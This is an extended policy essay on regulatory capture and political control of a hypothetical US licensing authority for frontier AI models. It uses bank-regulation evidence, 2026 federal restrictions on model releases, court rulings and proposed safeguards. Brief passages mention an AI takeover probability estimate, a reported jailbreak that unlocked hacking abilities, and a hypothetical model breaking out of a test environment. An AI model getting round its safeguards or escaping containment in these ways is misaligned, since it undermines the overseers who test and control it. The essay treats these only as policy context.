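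State examiners were especially lenient when the local economy was weak. The gap widened by about half when local unemployment rose by one standard deviation. State agencies with less money and expertise were also more lenient, but the researchers found no support for the theory that examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. The 2012 version reported that capture by industry could explain some of the differences between states. The later version puts more weight on concern for local jobs. Protecting those jobs is a legitimate public aim, even if it leads examiners to act too late.

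Cultural capture could look much the same. A state examiner who is lenient with a bank during a recession may care about its borrowers, or may feel loyal to bankers from her own town. The study did not measure friendships or admiration. The Fed-supervised banks in it had less than $10 billion in assets, so it provides little evidence about Wall Street. Federal examiners could also have been stricter than state examiners and still too lenient, so the study does not refute Kwak's charge against the Fed. It does show that regulators can apply the same rules to the same banks very differently.

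### The inquiry commission and its dissenters

Congress created the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the causes of the crisis. In January 2011 its six Democratic appointees concluded that the crisis had been avoidable. They said regulators had ample power in many areas but chose not to use it, and blamed a "widely accepted faith" in markets' ability to correct themselves. Their explanation is close to Kwak's, although a widely accepted faith need not have come from the banks.

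The four Republican appointees dissented. Keith Hennessey, Douglas Holtz-Eakin and Bill Thomas gave more weight to a worldwide surplus of credit and pointed out that countries with quite different regulators also had housing bubbles and bank failures. Peter Wallison blamed American housing policy, particularly the government's pressure on the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to support loans to lower-income borrowers.

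Hennessey and his colleagues were right that Wall Street's friendships in Washington could not have caused bank failures across Europe. But regulators abroad could have held the same beliefs. Adair Turner, who took over Britain's financial regulator during the crisis, also used the phrase "cognitive capture" to describe regulators who solved problems with a bank instead of enforcing the rules. A belief that spread through so many countries probably came more from the economic theory of the time than from any one group's social ties, although banks helped to make that theory prestigious.

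Many people with no reason to please the banks also failed to predict the crash. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong studied the home purchases of 400 managers who worked with mortgage securities, and found little sign that even they had seen it coming. If bankers risked their own homes on a mistaken belief, regulators could have made the same mistake independently.

### How to tell these explanations apart

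Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White* that it is hard to identify culture's influence on a particular decision. However, the competing explanations predict different behaviour.

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is correct |
|---|---|
| Legal limits | Officials record the problem, ask for more power and become stricter when they get it |
| Competition among regulators | Officials are most lenient with firms that pay large fees and could easily leave |
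| Forecasting error | People who never deal with the industry make the same mistakes |
| Independent ideology | Officials held the belief before taking the job and apply it to other industries |
| Cultural capture | Officials become more lenient after contact with a firm, even when the evidence is the same |

To test the prediction that contact with a bank makes examiners more lenient toward it, a regulator could randomly assign 50 examiners to work inside a bank for two years and another 50 to read the same documents at headquarters. It would then ask all 100 to rate a loan file, with the bank's name on half of the copies and an invented bank's name on the rest. If only the examiners who worked inside the bank are more lenient when the file carries its name, contact with the bank has influenced them.

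A researcher would also have to check which group's ratings were more accurate, because the examiners inside the bank might have learned something reassuring that was not in the documents. If loans they rated as safe failed more often than loans the headquarters group rated as safe, this extra knowledge would do little to justify their ratings.

Nobody ran such an experiment before 2008. On the available evidence, fees best explain the OTS's conduct, and Greenspan's long-held ideology best explains the Fed's reluctance to write mortgage rules. Cultural capture is most convincing as an explanation for the deference Beim's witnesses described. It probably also made the other failures more likely, but nobody can say by how much.

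### Shared beliefs about AI

Kwak expects cultural capture to be strongest when an industry has high status and an admirable purpose, its staff resemble its regulators and know them socially, and the issues are technically complex. Frontier AI meets these conditions at least as well as finance did. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were already worried about officials' admiration for AI executives.

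People in parts of the field also have unusually close personal ties. When the foundation Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, it disclosed that its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both researchers also advised the foundation. The Amodeis later helped found Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works, and Christiano joined CAISI. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has funded much of the AI risk research done outside the companies.

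These ties show that people in the laboratories, the government and the main source of funding could have formed their views together. They don't show that Christiano has favoured anyone. The effect on an authority would also depend on which belief its staff shared.

Officials who came from venture capital, or who thought mainly about competition with China, might believe, like many people in the industry, that the risk from AI is small. Officials with this belief would tend to approve models quickly and ask few questions. This would be corrosive if the risk was serious, but it would help newcomers about as much as the leading developers.

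Many safety researchers think the risk from AI is extreme. In 2023 Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. A regulator who believed that would have a strong reason to be strict with every developer, including old friends. Kwak contrasts bank regulators with the staff of the Environmental Protection Agency, who often join because they want to protect the environment. An AI authority might attract similarly committed people. David Sacks might still call their strictness capture if it kept out competitors. The charge would be more convincing if they blocked open-weight models and start-ups while approving equally dangerous models from the leading developers.

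The belief most useful to the leading developers would be that only they can manage the danger. The SEC's programme rested on very similar thinking. It let the largest investment banks use their own models because the banks seemed sophisticated enough to measure their own risks. Anthropic has long argued that if powerful AI is coming anyway, companies focused on safety should be at the frontier. An official who accepted this might see any delay to Anthropic as dangerous, because a less careful company could overtake it. She might then approve a weak application from Anthropic and reject a similar one from a newcomer, believing that she was protecting the public.

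This belief could also be true. A company with years of experience in testing models may well be safer than one that has just trained its first. An authority should give credit for that experience when there is evidence of it, but not assume it from a company's name. Officials could check whether names were affecting decisions by giving reviewers invented applications. Suppose 40 reviewers assess the same application, half of them under the name of Alder, the imaginary leading developer, and half under the name of an unknown start-up. If 14 of the 20 approve Alder's and only six approve the start-up's, reputation is influencing decisions that should be based on evidence.

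Embedded evaluators would work under much the same conditions as the examiners whom Beim's witnesses described. A METR evaluator at Anthropic who eats lunch with the company's researchers every day may find it harder to write that their work is inadequate, but she may also hear about a problem that no document mentions. METR could ask its embedded staff and an outside group to predict, for example, whether a model will break out of a test environment within six months. If the embedded staff's predictions were consistently more optimistic and less accurate, METR would have a reason to rotate them more often.

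AI has one advantage over pre-crisis finance because its experts disagree loudly in public. Rajan had few allies at the Fed's conference in 2005, whereas prominent AI researchers have argued for years over whether the technology could kill everyone, and employees such as Jacob Coxon have left leading developers to warn about it. An authority could hire people from several sides of that argument. If it hired mainly from one group of friends, its staff could disagree much less than experts outside it do.

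## When the government of the day controls the licence

Even if an authority hired staff with a wide range of views, the president might still make its decisions. A licence is under political control when elected politicians, or people they appoint, decide who gets it. Some political control is normal in a democracy. A president who campaigned on AI safety could reasonably tell the authority to test models for longer. Political control becomes improper when a decision depends on something unrelated to the licence's purpose, such as whether a developer's executives have criticised the president.

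In industry capture, firms move regulation towards what they want, while political control comes from the government and can hurt the whole industry. A captured authority might approve a dangerous model because Alder, the imaginary leading developer, has spent years building relationships with its officials, whereas a politically controlled authority might reject a safe model because Alder turned down a government contract.

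The two combine when a government rewards its friends. In the earlier hypothetical application, a 60-day delay cost the leading developer about $1.1 billion. If friendship with the White House made such a delay 20 percentage points less likely, that friendship would be worth $220 million per model, about nine times what Meta reported spending on federal lobbying in 2024. Even a developer that preferred a neutral authority would have to compete for favour, because its rivals might do so. The law and economics scholar Fred McChesney called the government's side of this bargain rent extraction, in which politicians threaten to impose a cost and firms pay them not to.

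The licence would then serve the favoured developers rather than the industry as a whole. This would count as capture if those developers had worked to bring it about, but not if they merely benefited from a president's grudge against a rival.

### A voluntary order, then a shutdown

In the summer of 2026 the federal government came closer than ever to licensing frontier models. In April Anthropic had announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities. President Trump was due to sign an executive order in response on 21 May, but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. He signed a scaled-back version on 2 June, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

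*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) provides for early government access to models and for developers and officials to choose together which "trusted partners" may use a model first. It also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But this disclaimer applies only to that section, and a separate clause preserves agencies' existing powers, so officials could still require a licence if another law allowed it.

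Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export controls to order Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or the related Fable 5, which was already on general release. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

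The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had issued three opinions since 2009 saying that export controls did not cover remote use of cloud software, provided that no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

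On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restored Fable worldwide. Cyber Security News (2026) says his letter cited several commitments by Anthropic, including one to work with the government on release protocols for future models. The government had therefore gained some influence over Anthropic's later releases without any AI statute.

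### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. Instead, at the government's request, it began with what it called "a small group of trusted partners", whose names it shared with officials. The group had about 20 members, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report in The Information that the administration would approve customers case by case.

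OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. It was under no legal order, but it had just seen the government force Anthropic to withdraw its best models. Altman called the limited release "bad news" at the time. After the government dropped its objection to a wider release in July, he told CNBC that the process had been "very productive". He may have meant it, but a company that will soon need the same officials' goodwill for its next model has a strong reason to praise them in public.

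The White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. If officials deny making a decision, a developer has nothing to appeal against, and its competitors cannot find out whether it got special treatment.

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order required, but did not publish it, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress. In October the Federation of American Scientists complained that there were still no established criteria for choosing trusted partners.

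ARI's complaint in August suggests that the government kept restricting releases after GPT-5.6. But as long as the framework remains secret, outsiders will struggle to tell whether a developer that delays a model is acting on its own judgement or at an official's request.

### Did the government have good reasons?

The security concerns were serious. Researchers had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards, that unlocked abilities such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them. Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An official who believed this could hardly spend a year writing a regulation before acting. A staggered release would also give American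 intelligence agencies time to find threats before hostile governments got the model.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes the evidence. The company had seen the jailbreak uncover only a few minor, known flaws, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and a method that exposes minor flaws might also expose serious ones. But if its comparison was right, a consistent standard would have covered GPT-5.5 too. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published the order, so outsiders could not check the government's reasoning.

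The administration's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models makes retaliation plausible, but the evidence for it is weak because the government also restricted OpenAI and lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. It is also unclear whether a rival was behind the order. Amazon raised the concern about jailbreaks, which the administration says Anthropic did not take seriously. Amazon builds its own AI models, but it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and stood to lose from the shutdown.

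Some of the government's critics accept that it had reason to act. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to secret, unlimited discretion. It imagines two scenarios, though nobody has shown that either has happened. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or the president could hold back one company's model while releasing one from a competitor he had invested in.

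The libertarian Cato Institute, which usually opposes licensing, reached a similar conclusion. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) argues that even a regulator like the FDA would have to give public reasons and hear appeals, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. He overstates his case when he says nobody could challenge the White House, since a customer did sue. But the controls lasted only 18 days, and few lawsuits are decided that quickly.

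Dean Ball also considers the security concerns legitimate, but he argues in Hyperdimensional that restricting the best models to a few approved users is dangerous in itself, because those users will mostly be already powerful organisations, including the government. His employer, OpenAI, would profit from wider access, but his argument doesn't depend on that. If a model can find flaws in any company's software, approved users gain an advantage over everyone else.

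### What Trump v. Slaughter changed

For decades, Congress tried to protect some regulators from this kind of pressure by limiting the president's power to dismiss them. The Supreme Court ended most of that protection in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Trump had fired two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), and later Christopher Hanson of the NRC, without alleging misconduct. The law allowed him to dismiss FTC members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June the Court ruled six to three that this limit was unconstitutional, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld it.

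The majority's reasoning would almost certainly apply to an AI licensing authority. The majority held that an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, and that the president must be able to remove the people who exercise that power. An authority that refused Alder a licence would be exercising executive power in this sense. The ruling makes little difference to the FRONTIER Act, whose Under Secretary would already work for the president, but it greatly weakens plans like Blumenthal and Hawley's for an independent oversight body.

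The Court left some exceptions. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI authority would not have. In *Slaughter* it suggested that a body that only investigates and informs Congress might not be exercising executive power. Congress might therefore be able to protect the people who test a model, but not the official who decides whether to license it. A president could still ignore the testers' findings, but the public would know if the testers had published them.

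Congress could also require a commission to have a minimum number of members, or a supermajority vote, before it acts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). These rules could stop one party from acting alone, but a president could then disable the commission by firing enough of its members. If models needed approval before release, no new model could be approved, which would benefit developers with models already on sale. Developers could release whatever they liked if the commission only had the power to block models.

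### Independence from whom?

The Court's majority thought that protecting an agency from the president tended to make it more dependent on Congress rather than free of politics. This could help the leading developers, which lobby Congress and spend heavily on congressional elections. If a senator threatened an independent authority's budget, as Senator Domenici threatened the NRC's, the authority would have no president to defend it, so it would have a reason to avoid antagonizing the industry. It would still depend on the developers for information. The Civil Aeronautics Board, an independent commission, protected established airlines for decades.

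An authority under the president would have a stronger defender and a clearer line of responsibility. The majority argued that voters can punish misuse of power only if they know whom to blame. Voters are better able to do this after a famous disaster than when a competitor's licence is delayed for two months without explanation. Presidential control also doesn't keep industry out, because developers can lobby a president and need to persuade only one person. The FAA is part of a cabinet department and still relied too heavily on Boeing.

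So the trade-off is real but not strict. An agency can be both controlled by the president and captured by industry, and it can resist industry without legal independence. The FDA's commissioner serves at the president's pleasure, yet the agency regularly refuses to approve drugs, largely because it has its own experts and controls entry to the market. The president might be unable to remove the members of a private board such as the one Thomas proposes, but the developers would elect some of them.

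### One licence under two administrations

Suppose Congress lets an authority approve models before release, and the president can dismiss its head at will. Alder, a developer, supported the winning presidential candidate, and its rival Birch supported the loser. The authority reviews Alder's models in 30 days and Birch's in 90, always with a plausible technical reason. If Birch releases two models a year and each extra 60 days costs it $1.1 billion, it loses almost $9 billion over a four-year term. Then the other party wins, and under the same law Birch gets the 30-day reviews and Alder the 90-day ones.

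After eight years Alder and Birch have lost about the same amount, so an investigator who looked only at the averages would find no bias between them. But Cedar, a newcomer with friends in neither party, has waited 90 days every time. Even if its models are as good as theirs, it reaches the market two months behind whichever rival is in favour, in an industry where a lead may last only a few months. The public is also less safe, because officials spend the least time checking the developer they favour.

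Alder and Birch might respond by asking for neutral rules, because each can expect to be out of favour half the time. Ball says that the cryptocurrency industry came to prefer clear regulation after its treatment by the Biden administration, and that AI developers were starting to prefer it too in 2026. Alder and Birch might instead each spend part of the $9 billion at stake on keeping their respective parties in office.

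The second response would become more attractive if the models helped to win elections. A government could give its own party early access to Alder's best model, as the Center for American Progress feared, and Alder would have every reason to cooperate because it would depend on the government for its licence. If this decided even one close election, control of the licence would not pass to Birch's friends, and the government would depend on Alder to stay in power.

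Congress might be unable to take the licensing power back. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority in *Slaughter*, wrote separately that a president would probably veto a bill that reduced his control over regulation, so Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to pass it. Before creating the power, legislators who trust the present administration should therefore consider how the party they trust least would use it.

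## Safeguards built into the authority

After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can do little to protect the head of an AI licensing authority from the president. Congress can still decide whom the authority hires, where its money comes from, what it publishes and who may challenge its decisions. Most proposed safeguards against capture use one of these powers.

### Cooling-off periods, shares and pay

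A cooling-off period makes officials wait before they work or lobby for companies they used to regulate, so they have less reason to be lenient in the hope of a job. The main federal rule only bars senior officials from contacting their old agency on a company's behalf for a year, and they can join the company immediately. Someone who had reviewed models for the authority could leave for Alder, the imaginary leading developer, and help write its next application without waiting.

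Even this mild restriction seems to matter to officials. It applies once their base salary passes a threshold. Using payroll data on 22 million federal employees, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) found in *Closing the Revolving Door* that an unusually large number earned just below that threshold. Some had apparently accepted lower pay to avoid limits on their later jobs. Drexel LeBow's summary of the research, also titled *Closing the Revolving Door*, reports estimates that removing every restriction would make regulators almost 3% more lenient, while tightening the restrictions would shrink the supply of public-sector workers by only about 0.14%.

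Evidence from the states is less encouraging. Law and Long (2011), in *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners*, found that commissioners in states with revolving-door laws were less likely to move to the private sector, but also had less expertise and served shorter terms. Their *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (2012) found that the laws lowered industrial electricity prices only temporarily. Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025) report that similar laws for state legislators discouraged new candidates and kept incumbents in office.

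An AI authority would probably lose more recruits than these averages suggest, because few federal employees could earn $1 million a year elsewhere. The official in the earlier example earned $200,000 and could have earned $1 million at a developer. If the ban made her spend two years in another $200,000 job before joining one, it would cost her $1.6 million. The authority would have to pay her an extra $400,000 a year over a four-year term to make up for that. Otherwise it might attract mainly people whom developers didn't want to hire.

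Legislators could reduce this drawback by restricting only the most worrying jobs. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the rules should depend on an official's agency and new role. An AI authority could bar former staff for two years from working on licence applications, but let them do safety research immediately.

A ban on owning shares in any AI developer would deal with a recruit's financial ties to her old employer. Present law keeps officials away from matters that affect their own shares. Because one licensing decision can affect several developers, an official with shares in one might have to sit out decisions about others. Federal law lets officials who have to sell shares postpone the tax on their gains. But a recruit can't sell shares that have not vested, so she would have to give them up. The ban also wouldn't affect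 her friendships with former colleagues or the opinions she brought with her.

Higher pay at the authority would make a future job with a developer less tempting. In the earlier example, staying silent about a dangerous test result raised the official's chance of a job offer by 20 percentage points but carried an expected penalty of $400,000. If the authority paid her $500,000 a year, the job would be worth only $2 million more to her over four years. The higher chance of an offer would then be worth $400,000, the same as the expected penalty, so she would no longer gain by staying silent. Paying 200 people an extra $300,000 each would cost $60 million a year.

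Thomas doubts that Congress would ever let civil servants earn the $1 million that he considers the market rate for AI engineers. Congress has let financial regulators pay more than the ordinary civil service does, but still far less than $1 million. An authority might not need to match the developers' pay, since some people will accept less for public work, but there is no good evidence on how much less.

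### Money and testing staff

An authority funded by yearly appropriations may face budget threats from legislators, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did from Senator Pete Domenici. If companies can take their fees to another regulator, an authority funded by those fees may treat them as customers, as the Office of Thrift Supervision did. A compulsory levy with its rate set in statute would keep companies from taking their fees elsewhere and make yearly budget threats harder to carry out, but Congress could still change the statute. In 2025 it cut the maximum that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by almost half.

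The authority could spend much of the money on its own testers and computers, which would make it less dependent on what developers chose to tell it. A hundred testers at $500,000 each, with $100 million of computing, would cost $150 million a year, about a quarter of the NRC's budget in 2004. The FDA's ability to reanalyse drug trials and the flaws that Britain's AISI has found in AI models suggest that in-house expertise works. The testers would also need access to the models, so the authority should be able to refuse a licence to any developer that withholds it.

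### Records, inspectors and internal critics

A public log of officials' contacts with developers would make private lobbying and political favours easier to find. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly doubted that disclosure alone would restrain the industry, and one thought reporting lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. But a log would help investigators show who had asked for a decision, which is often the hardest part of proving capture.

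The authority should also publish the reasons for its decisions, including the evidence it rejected. The NRC kept no record of the meeting at which it let the damaged Davis-Besse reactor keep running. An AI authority could not publish everything, since details of a hacking method might help criminals. Nguyen and colleagues suggest publishing ratings, giving findings to the developer in confidence and classifying details of dangerous capabilities. Officials might then classify something because it embarrassed them, so someone outside the licensing staff would need to review what they classify.

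An inspector general could investigate the authority from within. Inspectors general supplied some of the best evidence about the NRC, the FAA and the SEC, but their most important reports came after the damage. The president can also dismiss inspectors general, and President Trump removed about 17 in January 2025.

A whistleblower who knows about a hidden test result can report it before the authority grants a licence. Protection from dismissal might not be enough to persuade an employee with $5 million in unvested shares to do so. Some American laws give whistleblowers part of the money the government recovers, but if a warning prevents a disaster, there might be no money to recover. An AI law could offer fixed rewards instead, although these would also attract some false reports.

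To counter shared beliefs, the authority could have an internal team argue against every approval. For example, two reviewers could have ten days to write the best case for refusing Alder's licence, and the head of the authority would have to answer it in writing. This would cost little, but the exercise could become a ritual that everyone ignored. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth found in laboratory studies that people who sincerely disagreed made a group think harder than people playing devil's advocate did. The authority should therefore choose sceptics for the team and not punish them when they are wrong.

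### Public advocates

Many American states fund an advocate who represents consumers when electricity companies ask to raise prices. The advocate hires economists, questions the companies' figures and can usually appeal. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller found that regulators in states with these advocates tended to allow companies lower profits. This is some of the best evidence for any of the safeguards, although states that created advocates may already have been tougher on the companies.

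An AI advocate could give the authority a second opinion on applications that few outsiders could afford to analyse. The advocate would need technical staff as well as lawyers. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who valued public comments that contained data and technical recommendations. But the advocate would have a harder job than its counterparts in electricity, because electricity consumers mostly agree that they want lower bills, whereas the public wants models to be both safe and useful.

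### Tripartism

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed giving outsiders much more power. Under their system, called tripartism, a public-interest group joins the regulator and the company as a third party. The group receives all the information the regulator has, takes part in negotiations, and has the same right as the regulator to take the company to court.

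Ayres and Braithwaite's simplest example is workplace safety. An elected union representative accompanies the government inspector, attends the meeting at the end of the inspection and receives a copy of the report. If the inspector fails to act on a dangerous machine, the representative can act instead. When they wrote, most Australian states had recently adopted something similar. The group can be self-interested. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest that car rental companies could police the quality of cars. Similarly, banks and hospitals might help to police AI models that could attack their computers.

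Tripartism is meant to prevent capture while preserving useful cooperation between regulators and companies. A study of 96 Australian agencies found that regulators prosecuted less when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors repeatedly and hired many of those inspectors from the industry. These conditions help regulators and companies trust each other, but they also make capture easier. A frontier AI authority would probably meet all of them. Rotating officials or giving them rigid rules would make capture harder but useful cooperation less likely.

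Ayres and Braithwaite explain the dilemma with a game from the political scientist John Scholz. Each year a company decides whether to make a real effort to cut pollution or evade the rules, and an agency decides whether to enforce them flexibly or strictly. The table shows how much pollution the company removes and what it pays.

| | Flexible enforcement | Strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Company makes an effort | 100 tons; $2 million | 125 tons; $4 million |
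| Company evades | 50 tons; $1 million | 75 tons; $3 million |

The company saves $1 million by evading and the agency removes another 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other does. If they play only once, they end up with 75 tons removed and a $3 million bill, although both would prefer 100 tons and $2 million.

The agency and the company can do better if they play the game every year. The agency can be flexible if the company made an effort the year before, and strict if it didn't. A company that evades saves $1 million this year, but then pays an extra $1 million every year the two sides remain hostile. If it cares enough about future years, it will cooperate.

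Lobbying changes the game by making the agency care about the company's costs. Ayres and Braithwaite describe three possible results:

- In inefficient capture, the two sides start by cooperating, then the company evades and the agency stays flexible. The public loses 50 tons so that the company can save $1 million.
- In zero-sum capture, they start out hostile and the agency then gives up on strict enforcement. The public loses 25 tons and the company saves $2 million, so society loses overall if removing a ton is worth more than $80,000. Companies that obey the law also suffer.
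- In efficient capture, they start out hostile, but the agency stops making needlessly expensive demands and the company makes an effort in return. Pollution and costs both fall.

Carpenter and Moss would not call the last result capture, because the public gains.

A public-interest group makes the two harmful kinds of capture more expensive. Suppose winning over the agency costs $400,000 a year. A company that can save $1 million by evading the rules will pay. If it must also win over two public-interest groups at $400,000 each, the total is $1.2 million, and obeying the rules is cheaper.

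This arithmetic is less reassuring for frontier AI. In the earlier hypothetical application, a 60-day delay cost the leading developer about $1.1 billion. Even at $10 million each, capturing an authority and ten groups would cost only $110 million, about a tenth of that.

### When the group is captured or hostile

If the company also captures the group, the group will ignore evasion just as the agency does. Ayres and Braithwaite rely on competition to prevent this. Members could vote out captured leaders, or a new group could replace the old one. They also think some activists would refuse any bribe, which would waste the money the company had spent bribing the others.

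Secrecy would weaken this protection in AI. Ayres and Braithwaite want every member of the group to see the regulator's information, so that members can tell whether their leaders are doing a good job. An AI authority could probably show its most sensitive test results only to a few people with security clearance. The other members would have to trust them, and a developer would need to win over only those few people.

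A group that rejected any compromise could do as much damage as a captured one. Suppose it always goes to court and wins strict enforcement, even when the company has made an effort. Making an effort then costs the company $4 million and evasion costs $3 million, so the company evades, and the public gets 75 tons instead of the 125 the group wanted. An AI group that wanted to stop all frontier development might not mind this result, and a developer might secretly fund such a group to hold up its rivals.

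Ayres and Braithwaite reply that groups often become hostile because regulators exclude them. A group that can't see whether a company made an effort can't reward that effort, and may settle for symbolic victories that please its supporters. A hostile group would also have to persuade a judge. They acknowledge a study by Scholz, which found that labour involvement made workplace safety enforcement less effective. However, the study measured involvement by the number of worker complaints, which bad enforcement may have caused.

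Even a badly informed group might be useful. *Activists versus Captured Regulators* models activists who know less than the regulator and impose real costs, but can still make the public better off by disciplining a regulator that industry has captured. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation* is more pessimistic and argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence.

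Ayres and Braithwaite called their case "purely theoretical". Braithwaite, who once ran a federation of Australian consumer groups, has since gone further, arguing in *Responsive regulation* that without a third party, money will capture and corrupt regulation. That claim is too strong, since the FDA often refuses drug companies without giving an outside group these powers. But tripartism would fill an important gap, because American courts presume that they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

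Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with a concrete injury, actual or imminent, so a campaign group might be unable to sue over a model that had not yet hurt anyone. Congress could work around this limit by letting the group appeal to a panel inside the authority.

### Second regulators, sunsets and courts

A second regulator can catch what a captured one ignores. If two regulators each missed 20% of dangerous models, and their mistakes were independent, both would miss only 4%. But if both relied on the same misleading data from Alder, the second might catch almost nothing the first had missed. Overlap also increases false alarms. If each independently blocked 10% of safe models by mistake, together they would block 19%. Alder could survive the extra delays more easily than a newcomer could.

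States could keep their own safety laws and investigate what the federal authority neglected. This would help protect against a lenient federal government, but states can also be lenient, as their bank examiners were. Companies must not be able to choose between the regulators, the way savings banks did before 2008.

A sunset clause would end the authority's powers after a fixed term, such as seven years, unless Congress renewed them. This would address Justice Gorsuch's warning that a president could veto any attempt to take such powers back. But it would also help developers who wanted no regulation, since they would only have to block renewal. The sunset is therefore better if presidential abuse is a greater danger than corrosive capture. Otherwise, it would be better to keep the law in force by default and require an independent review.

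Judicial review mainly protects against arbitrary decisions and political favouritism. Congress could let courts review approvals and failures to act, as well as refusals. Judges would be good at checking whether officials had followed the rules and answered the main objections, but most could not tell whether a model was safe. Lawsuits also take months, and the leading developers can best afford them.

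### How good is the evidence?

This table rates the evidence that each safeguard reduces capture, not how sensible the safeguard sounds. The only strong evidence comes from the pollution audits in Gujarat, and it is for several changes made together.

| Safeguard | Main route it blocks | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off periods | Hope of a future job | Weak: small or temporary effects |
| Ban on holding shares | Financial ties to a past employer | Absent |
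| Competitive pay | Hope of a future job | Weak: mostly theory |
| Compulsory levy | Budget threats, dependence on fees | Weak: case histories |
| In-house testing | Information capture | Weak: promising cases at the FDA and AISI |
| Random assignment, pooled pay and rechecks | Evaluators' wish to please clients | Strong: a randomised trial |
| Published contacts and reasons | Private lobbying, political favours | Weak: experts are doubtful |
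| Inspector general and whistleblowers | Concealment | Weak: often too late |
| Internal team against approval | Shared beliefs | Weak: laboratory studies only |
| Public advocate | One-sided lobbying | Weak: utility regulation |
| Tripartism | Hidden leniency | Absent for licensing |
| Second regulator | Capture of a single agency | Weak: mixed results in banking |
| Sunset clause | Entrenched capture | Absent |
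| Judicial review | Political favouritism, arbitrary decisions | Weak |

### Choosing between safeguards

Some safeguards in the table undermine others, so legislators could not simply adopt them all. The most serious conflict is that strict employment bans make it harder to hire people who understand the industry. Higher pay would help, but it would also put more staff above the salary at which the federal restrictions begin.

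Outside scrutiny makes it harder to protect secrets and issue licences quickly. If an advocate, a public-interest group and a state could each delay a licence by 30 days in turn, a newcomer might wait three extra months. Setting a single deadline for all objections would remove most of that delay. The authority could also use the levy to fund free testing of newcomers' models.

A reasonable package would therefore include well-paid testers, a levy, narrow employment restrictions, a ban on owning shares, a public log and an internal team of sceptics. A public advocate with security clearance could appeal against approvals, and developers could appeal against refusals. An inspector general would recheck a random tenth of tests, and states would keep their own laws.

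### Alder's application under the package

Alder first says that its new model is only a small upgrade of a licensed one. The advocate sees this claim and can challenge it, so Alder could not hide a major change as easily as Boeing hid the redesign of MCAS. But an official still has to decide when a change is too large to count as a small upgrade, and no formula will settle every case.

Alder then submits its evidence. Whistleblower rewards and penalties for false statements make it risky for Alder to leave out a bad result, but they offer much less protection if Alder never ran the test that would have produced one. The authority's own testers may still find the danger if they think to look for it.

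How hard testers look for flaws is one of the decisions most vulnerable to industry influence. Suppose that each day of testing has a 10% chance of revealing a hidden flaw. A tester would have a 79% chance of finding it in 15 days, but only a 41% chance in five. If she hoped to work for Alder, she could stop after five days and truthfully report that she had found nothing. The authority could require at least 15 days of testing, but it would be harder to make her use them imaginatively. A recheck might expose her, but there would be only a 10% chance of one.

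The head of the authority must then estimate the chance of a catastrophe. In the earlier example, a model passed if that chance was one in 10,000 and failed if it was one in 100. The sceptics argue for one in 100, and the head publishes a careful explanation of why she prefers one in 10,000. The advocate appeals, but the judge finds that the head considered the evidence and upholds the licence. If she chose the lower figure because she admired Alder, or because the president had threatened to dismiss her, her published reasons might not reveal it.

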